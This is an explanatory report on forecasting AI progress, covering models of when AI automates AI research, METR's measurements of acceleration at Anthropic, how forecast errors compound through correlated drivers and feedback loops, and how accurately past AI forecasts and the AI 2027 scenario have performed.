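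Research judgement also limits how much AI can speed up research, because a system that writes excellent code may still choose the wrong experiment or misread its result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, a fast improvement in a skill that many people expected to remain human for longer. But the ability to choose which project to pursue is harder to test, because the results may take months to arrive.

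Some tasks may resist automation. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast (Amdahl's law). Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold, so the last few tasks affect the speed most. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) reaches a similar result for the long run. In its model, the growth of research capacity depends on whichever is slower, the rate at which effective compute grows or the rate at which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

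Partial automation can also produce a temporary spurt of progress. If training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI learns to improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half, even if that stage becomes free. A forecaster who extended the trend from the middle of the spurt would greatly overestimate later progress.

Finally, some steps take time. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can last three months or more, although developers can keep improving an existing model in the meantime. METR's researchers do not find any of the evidence for these brakes overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. That seems right, but planners should not read it as a forecast of such an acceleration, because it reflects only a lack of conclusive evidence against one.

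### Two models of when AI takes over AI research

Two public models use these ideas to forecast dates. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, built the simpler one in about 15 hours and published it in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario AI 2027, released that model in December 2025 and had updated it by August 2026.

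| | METR's simple model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 | 33 in the version Kwa reviewed |
| Main inputs | Compute, human staff, the share of research that AI already does | Compute, human staff, coding ability, research judgement |
| First milestone | AI does 99% of AI research | AI can replace all of a leading developer's programmers |
| Date | Median in late 2032 | Medians of 2030 and mid-2032 from two of its authors in December 2025; slightly earlier since |
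| What moves the date most | How fast improvements get harder to find, and how fast better AI leads to more automation | At first, whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last; now, how much AI speeds up coding and how quickly that grows |

Kwa's model has one equation for the growth of software efficiency *S*:

growth in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*), as in Amdahl's law. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and a higher β makes each improvement harder to find. A second equation makes *f* rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, so *f* approaches 100% without reaching it.

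Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Kwa's text gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another, but the real uncertainty is far larger than that difference. A β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, moves the date to 2034. The date moves beyond 2036 only if automation also responds unusually slowly to better AI.

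Automation has a modest direct effect in this model. With Kwa's exponents, a hundred times as much labour multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5, and growth in compute contributes more. But the model takes the growth of compute as given, so its range of dates doesn't account for a blockade, a collapse in investment or any other shock to the chip supply. The AI Futures Model also lacks the links to the wider economy that GATE includes.

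The AI Futures Model describes the loop in more detail. It estimates when AI will take over coding, when AI will match the best human researchers' judgement, and how fast AI will then improve itself. In the December version's median case, improvements in research judgement alone would not sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster. That version also put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did, mostly because of corrections to how it modelled AI's help with research, and less because of new evidence about AI.

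Kwa's main criticism concerns the original AI Futures Model's use of the time horizon to predict when coding will be automated. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before, and changing it can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. There is a reason to expect easier doublings, since a system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. But past data cannot determine how soon that would happen, because curves that fit the same measurements closely can lead to either an infinite horizon or one of a few months by 2030.

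The forecasters largely accepted this. By August they gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and also used AI companies' revenue. A simplified version of the new method assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. One forecaster's median guesses are that the uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that the uplift will be 20 when AI can replace the programmers. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts that point in spring 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, about the lowest value that forecaster considers plausible, the date would move to spring 2030, so the result is now much less sensitive to one guess.

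Uplift is more meaningful than the time horizon but harder to measure. The paper relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that one such survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own gains. Experiments have problems too. METR had found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower in early 2025, and it began a larger study that August. By February, METR (2026) considered the new data unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refuse probably gain the most from AI, so the study probably underestimates uplift.

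The similarity between the two models' dates is weak confirmation, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and kept many of its assumptions. Kwa also could not test the simple model on earlier years, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. One author gives a 60% chance that AI can replace the programmers by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. A firm that expects governments or developers to slow AI down should use later dates.

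### What measurements inside the companies show

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR information about its training methods and compute use, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. On these figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

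METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The arrival of models that reason step by step cannot explain it on its own either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributed faster progress on three of four capability measures to these models, but the first such model appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period.

The assessment measures speed on tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR warns that this may exaggerate the overall improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI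 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Even specialists had expected less acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi adds that the acceleration is much easier to see when the data include unreleased models. A forecaster who uses only public models may therefore notice a change in pace months late.

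Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its research and development work that Claude leads with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The rise shows that people are handing over whole pieces of work, which a count of AI-written code cannot show. But Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models, and Claude could lead 26% of the work without producing 26% of the progress. If that 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times, by Amdahl's law. The total effect could be larger, because AI also helps with much of the work that people still lead. It could be smaller if Claude mostly leads routine work, or work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

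Counts of code are weak evidence of faster research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. One response is that writing code faster lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Spending reflects how much researchers want the agents, but it can also rise because a new model is expensive. Staff estimates of their own productivity are even weaker evidence. Anthropic employees told METR that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, while the company's measured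 progress only doubled.

A doubling of speed also doesn't mean that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. To keep the loop going, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, which is too low, though the figure has been rising. This estimate predates METR's assessment and relies partly on engineers' own reports of their gains.

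*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the speed of progress is a poor test of whether AI self-improvement is sustaining itself. It uses a number, similar to the reproduction number for infections, that is above 1 when each round of improvement leads to a larger one and below 1 when each leads to a smaller one. The number can exceed 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is still below 1.

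AI companies hold most of the data that would narrow this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. One of their easiest suggestions to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that more staff would achieve little without more compute, that would suggest that adding AI researchers without adding chips would not speed up progress much either.

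## Why do forecast errors grow when the drivers interact?

Even a forecast of one isolated trend gets less accurate the further ahead it extends, because each year brings new surprises and nobody knows the trend's exact slope. AI depends on several drivers that affect one another, so a surprise in one often leads to surprises in the others. The combined error is larger if these links mostly amplify the surprises, and smaller if they mostly dampen them.

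### The error in a single trend

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) works out how quickly forecast error grows and tests the result on past technologies. It models progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a factory fire makes a product 10% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%.

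A forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. If one unit is the size of a typical yearly shock, the average squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The *τ* in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The *τ²/m* comes from the error in the estimated drift, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the size of the shocks from the same record. Taking the square root gives the typical error.

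| Years ahead | Typical error, 5-year record | Typical error, 16-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 yearly shocks | 1.1 yearly shocks |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

When a forecast looks further ahead than the length of the record, error in the estimated drift adds more uncertainty than future shocks do. METR's time-horizon record begins in 2019, so a forecast for 2035 is past that point. Measuring more often would not help much, because in this model the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values in the record.

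Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts from many past dates, each using only six years of data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with actual costs. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because bad years tend to follow one another. A version of the model that allows for this fitted well. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

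They then used 33 years of data to forecast the price of solar panels. The central forecast was a fall of about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Although this is one of the steadiest trends in modern technology, their formula gives a wide 95% range for 2030, from about an eighth of the central forecast to eight times it.

AI is probably harder to forecast than most of these technologies, because the fastest-improving ones were also the most erratic. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by a factor of 2.3 in an average year, but anything from almost no change to a fivefold drop was fairly normal. AI algorithms improve faster still, roughly threefold a year. Farmer and Lafond also used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, so they left out nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have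 known which technologies to leave out.

### Three drivers at once

Suppose AI progress is the product of three drivers, such as investment, the compute a dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms, and a forecaster is equally unsure about each. The standard deviation for each driver is 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so a typical error is a factor of about three. For one driver alone, 90% of outcomes would lie within a factor of 6.6 of the central forecast.

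When drivers multiply, their logarithms add. If every pair of drivers has the same correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is

0.5 × √(3 × (1 + 2ρ))

| How the errors move | Correlation | 90% range of the product, either way |
|---|---|---|
| They partly offset one another | −0.25 | A factor of about 10 |
| They are independent | 0 | About 27 |
| They partly move together | 0.5 | About 100 |
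| They move together completely | 1 | About 290 |

The range of outcomes depends on how the drivers' forecast errors are correlated, not on whether the drivers grow together. Investment and algorithms could both grow for decades without one ever exceeding its forecast because the other did. In practice, the investment loop connects them, so when algorithms improve more than forecast, investment tends to exceed its forecast too. This reinforcing link widens the range. The price of memory is a balancing link, which narrows the range, because a dollar tends to buy less compute than forecast when investment is higher than forecast.

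Forecasters seldom know how strongly the drivers are correlated. If they research each driver separately and then multiply the ranges as if the drivers were independent, they would get a factor of 27 where the right answer might be 100. Forecasts of several drivers can also go wrong together even when the drivers don't affect one another, as when a war cuts off both chips and investment.

Forecasting methods can have correlated errors too. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls at a steady rate over time, while under Wright's law it falls as cumulative production grows. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found the two almost equally accurate, because production tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that in the vast majority of cases they err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is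 therefore only weak evidence that either is right, and the same is true of two AI forecasts that both extend the recent growth of compute.

Interaction between the drivers adds more error the further ahead the forecast looks. Suppose the error in each driver is 0.5 at five years and the forecaster has 16 years of data. Farmer and Lafond's simple formula then gives an error of about 0.79 at ten years. Over the same five years, the range for the product grows from a factor of 27 to about 175 if the drivers are independent, and from about 100 to about 1,500 if their correlation is 0.5.

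### Loop gain

A feedback loop can magnify a small error even when the forecaster gets everything outside the loop right. Imagine that a better model brings its developer an extra $1 billion of revenue. The developer spends it on chips and research, which leads to another $0.8 billion, then $0.64 billion, and so on. If a fraction *k* of each change returns in the next round, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

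The original $1 billion eventually becomes $5 billion if *k* is 0.8 and $10 billion if *k* is 0.9, so a small error in estimating the strength of the loop doubles the answer. The error is also hard to notice early. After three rounds the two totals differ by only 16%, and after ten by 50%. If each round took a year, a forecaster could watch the loop for three years and still not know which total to expect.

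A balancing loop has a negative *k* and makes errors smaller. The total effect is 0.67 times the original change if *k* is −0.5 and 0.71 times if *k* is −0.4, so the same error of 0.1 in *k* matters very little.

Climate scientists have studied feedbacks for longer than AI forecasters have. For example, warming melts ice, so the Earth reflects less sunlight and warms further. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) tried to explain why estimates of global warming had barely narrowed in 30 years. Without feedbacks, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. A total feedback of 0.65 raises that to 3.4°C. Lowering the feedback by 0.13 gives 2.5°C, while raising it by 0.13 gives 5.5°C, so equal uncertainty in both directions produces a long tail of very high outcomes. When feedbacks triple the original change, an error in the feedback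 produces an error about nine times as large in the multiplier. Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of individual climate processes would not narrow the range much.

The formula applies to any linear feedback, according to an online climate textbook from UW Pressbooks, so the lesson also applies to AI's investment loop. Nobody has measured *k* for that loop with nearly the precision needed. If *k* reaches 1, the sum grows without limit, and the research loop has a similar threshold at r = 1.

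### Limits and thresholds

The formula can also overstate the total change. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, object that it holds only when the response is nearly linear. Feedbacks usually change strength as a system moves. Suppose that *k* is 0.8 or 0.9 as before, but that growing resistance, such as more expensive chips, subtracts 2% of the square of the total. A change of 1 then leads to a total of 3.7 or 5, instead of 5 or 10. Even with *k* at 1, where the formula gives infinity, the total is only about 7.

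This is a good reason to distrust the most extreme results of any simple loop model, in AI as well as climate. But nonlinear systems can have thresholds. In Zaliapin and Ghil's climate model, the Earth has two stable states, today's climate and a frozen one. A small disturbance has a large effect only when the system is at or near a tipping point, where it can move from one state to the other. A forecaster who has only seen the system far from that point has little evidence of where it lies.

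AI can cross a threshold of usefulness while its abilities improve smoothly. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, completes a 20-step job 36% of the time. At 99% per step it completes the job 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so 98% of the time. An employer who needs nine jobs in ten done correctly would not use the agent at 99% but might hand over the whole job at 99.9%. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the same effect in AI tests, where some abilities that seem to appear suddenly improve smoothly when researchers replace pass-or-fail scores with finer ones. Forecasters should therefore use the finer scores to predict capability, but they still need the pass mark to predict adoption, because customers often decide by it.

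### Changes of paradigm

Trends sometimes break. Several did in Farmer and Lafond's data, and the errors they measured include those breaks, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Those trends tracked the cost of fairly stable products, such as a watt of solar capacity, whereas a new paradigm in AI can change which inputs matter as well as how fast they grow. For example, the compute used while answering became much more important when developers turned to models that reason step by step.

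Researchers disagree about whether AI needs another such change. Sarma and colleagues report that those who think current methods need only small improvements expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think deep learning, the basis of today's models, will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Some sceptics add that today's systems may be unable to invent the methods that would replace them, in which case automating AI research would not solve the problem. Another year of chip sales data cannot settle this disagreement. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence would be whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can handle genuinely new kinds of problem.

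### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast about AI, unlike one about an eclipse, can affect the outcome by changing what investors, companies and governments do. Some forecasts help make themselves true. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to be first, which encourages the race that would bring it about. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a 2026 outlook for European decision-makers, describes a belief among Silicon Valley's leaders that the whole world will change within about three years. That belief already affects where they put money and people, so European firms feel its effects whether or not they share it.

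Other forecasts help to prevent what they predict. In May 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, as Fisher and Severini recount, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded with proposals for governing AI worldwide. If such measures work, the warning may later look mistaken even if it was right. A scenario can have effects even when it gives no probability, as when the stock market reacted to Citrini's scenario of mass job loss.

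Publishing a forecast can change the outcome so that no published figure is correct. Suppose that when forecasters publish a 60% chance of a serious AI accident, developers take more care and the true chance falls to 20%. When forecasters publish 20%, developers take less care and it rises to 60%. If the true chance falls by one percentage point for each point added to the forecast, a forecast of 40% stays correct after publication. But if developers take more care only when the forecast exceeds 50%, no forecast stays correct, because any forecast up to 50% leaves the true chance at 60% and any higher forecast lowers it to 20%. Forecasters can partly avoid the problem with a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of an accident if developers do not change their behaviour.

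### Can anyone forecast technology decades ahead?

Fisher and Severini give some reasons why long-range technological prediction has a poor reputation. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis made the opposite mistake. He fitted an S-curve (which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off) to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, so forecasters often cannot tell from past data alone when, or whether, growth will stop.

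Expert judgement is not a safe alternative. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Some sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, reject all long-term predictions about AI. Fisher and Severini think the dispute stems largely from differing beliefs about history, which technical knowledge of AI cannot settle.

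Researchers can measure how often long-range forecasts fail instead of judging from famous failures. Some trends have lasted for decades. The price of solar modules, for example, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, after inflation. The newest large test, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), examined how 120 technologies spread, from canals to mobile phones, and found remarkably similar S-curves. Even when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread, the paper's central forecasts were typically right to within a factor of two, decades ahead.

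An error of a factor of two can still lead to serious planning mistakes, since actual adoption could be 20% or 80% when the forecast was 40%. The range for a particular technology can be much wider. Wagenvoort and colleagues give a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year for solar power in 2050, a 16-fold difference. Their database also contains only mature technologies, so it can't be used to estimate how often promising technologies fail to spread at all.

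These results support long-range forecasts of AI's adoption more than forecasts of its capability or impact. The number of firms that use AI has a natural ceiling and many historical precedents, while AI's ability to do research has neither and contributes to its own growth. A new programme at INET Oxford, an economics institute, will study both how AI tools spread and how their abilities improve, which should show how far the older methods still apply.

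### How far ahead is a forecast useful?

The limits that forecasters have chosen differ mainly because they are forecasting different things.

| Horizon | Who chose it | What they forecast | Reason for stopping there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | appliedAI Institute | The speed of AI progress | Feedback loops become too hard to disentangle |
| 10 years | The economist Daron Acemoglu, cited by Fisher and Severini | AI's economic impact | Doubts about longer forecasts, especially of AI's effect on research |
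| 20 years | Farmer and Lafond | The cost of single technologies | Few records are long enough to test more; they call the cut-off somewhat arbitrary |
| Decades | Wagenvoort and colleagues | The spread of single technologies | No fixed limit; tests on past data support forecasts this long |

Simple methods already work for forecasting AI over much shorter periods. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that recent benchmark scores predict the next month's scores far better than a long-run average does.

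The appliedAI Institute's three-year timeframe suits forecasts of computing capacity. A data centre takes two to four years to build, so companies have already decided on most of the capacity that will exist within that period. After that, capacity depends on investments companies have yet to make, which depend on how good and how profitable AI becomes in the meantime. The institute recommends revisiting its assumptions every year.

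The institute is unsure how fast AI will progress even within three years, giving a 50% chance that the recent pace continues, 45% that progress accelerates and 5% that it levels off. Whether progress accelerates or continues at its recent pace depends mostly on whether AI's contribution to AI research compounds. Much of the institute's evidence dates from February 2026, before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so acceleration now deserves more weight than it did then.

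A planner can set a horizon by asking how large an error the decision can tolerate. For a firm that can cope with a factor of ten either way, the 90% range from the three invented drivers stays within that limit for about five years if the drivers' errors partly offset one another, just under three years if the errors are independent, and only about a year and a half if their correlation is 0.5. A firm that needs to know only whether AI will be cheaper than it is today can forecast much further ahead.

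## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Forecasters have predicted AI benchmark scores fairly well one year ahead, but three years ahead they expected far too little progress. Even one year ahead, they made large errors about AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI. This evidence comes from a handful of records, none of which yet tests a large set of forecasts more than about three years ahead.

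### Three years ahead

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

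Three of these questions were about how well language models would score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. Another question was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

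| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four surprises would be much stronger evidence than one if they were independent, but all four depended on language models getting better at reasoning. Treated as independent, the results favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, but treated as a single event, they do so by only two to four to one.

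The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. A planner should therefore start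 from the trend and depart from it only for a good reason.

### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast AI progress that year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster AI progress than most experts did.

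The last column of the table shows the change the median respondent expected as a percentage of the change that happened, so 100% would be a perfect forecast. Where OpenAI's o3 model set a new record while the survey was open, the calculation starts from that record.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected change / actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
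| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | About 700% |

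The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, though luck may have helped. The final RE-Bench score comes from one Google model on five of the seven tasks, and models that nobody tested might have done better. The OSWorld forecast missed about a quarter of the improvement, based on the corrected best score of 72.6%. Epoch AI had called that forecast fairly close when it put the best score at 66.3%.

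Some respondents did not extend the existing trend in scores on Cybench, a benchmark of problems from hacking contests. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This reasoning was plausible, but it made their forecasts worse.

The revenue forecast was too low for two reasons. The survey's starting figure was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even with the correct starting figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

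The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise the level for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Such forecasts are often graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The median forecasts averaged 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. A fourth question, on models' ability to persuade people, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

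The organisers have opened a second survey, introduced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It adds questions on how much AI speeds up its own development. Nobody can score it in full until 2026 is over.

### A scenario that its authors grade

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes AI's progress in detail until the end of 2027, by which time AI research is fully automated and has produced superintelligence. The project included many measurable predictions so that it could check them later. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed.

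The grade is based on the pace of each prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. That is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or roughly a fifth of the pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Averaging the paces within each category and then combining the categories gave results between 58% and 66%.

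They also use the grade to move the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the final acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so it would begin at the end of 2027. After allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff, they moved it to mid-2028.

The grade depends heavily on how they combine the predictions. If all 15 count equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. They rejected this method because seven of the 15 concern compute, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. The grade for the time horizon also depends on which forecast it is compared with. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of their old model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they published with the scenario, and that graph contained an error.

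By August the grade had risen, with *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) putting the pace at 70 to 90% and giving 75% as a summary figure. But the update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one that had done so badly, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Because the set of predictions changed, the higher grade does not show that AI progress sped up by that much.

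Their largest error in August was about public attention to AI, which hardly rose in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seems much more prominent to them than a year ago. One reader objected that people who write about AI mostly hear from others who care about it. The objection is a good one, and the survey result should stand. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects and make compute a priority by mid-2026, which the forecasters say does not seem to have happened.

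Because the authors graded their own predictions, they could choose the measures, the weights and, for some predictions, the result. Nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up AI research, so they had to grade that prediction against their own estimate. They gave it only 17%, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. That grade was harsh and they published their spreadsheet, so there is little sign that they were trying to flatter themselves. Still, an independent grader could reasonably have arrived at anything from about 60% to 85% in February.

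Even if every prediction graded so far were correct, the rest of the scenario could still be wrong. Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, argues that people who expect an explosive acceleration and people who expect slow, complicated change make similar predictions until AI becomes far more capable. One of the scenario's authors replied that some evidence should distinguish the two views earlier, and the newsletter conceded the point. So far, though, the graded predictions mostly cover the period before the acceleration, and a forecaster who expected no acceleration could have got many of them right.

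### How experts have changed their minds

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the same people answer more than once, so researchers can track how their beliefs change, whereas the results of two surveys of different people may differ only because of who took part.

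The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares predictions that panelists made in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 about how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale on which level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and among the public it barely changed. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. These changes are modest given how quickly AI advanced in those nine months. Superforecasters, who had made larger errors about AI than experts in the 2022 tournament, changed their predictions more.

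The panel's forecasts for 2026 soon looked too low. In April and May, panelists estimated the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, compared with a longest time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the improvement the panelists expected over eight months had come in under three weeks.

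The median expert also expected 8-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months at the seven-month doubling time that METR measured since 2019. Progress would therefore have had to slow sharply for the median forecast to be right, though many panelists had probably answered before they saw the new result.

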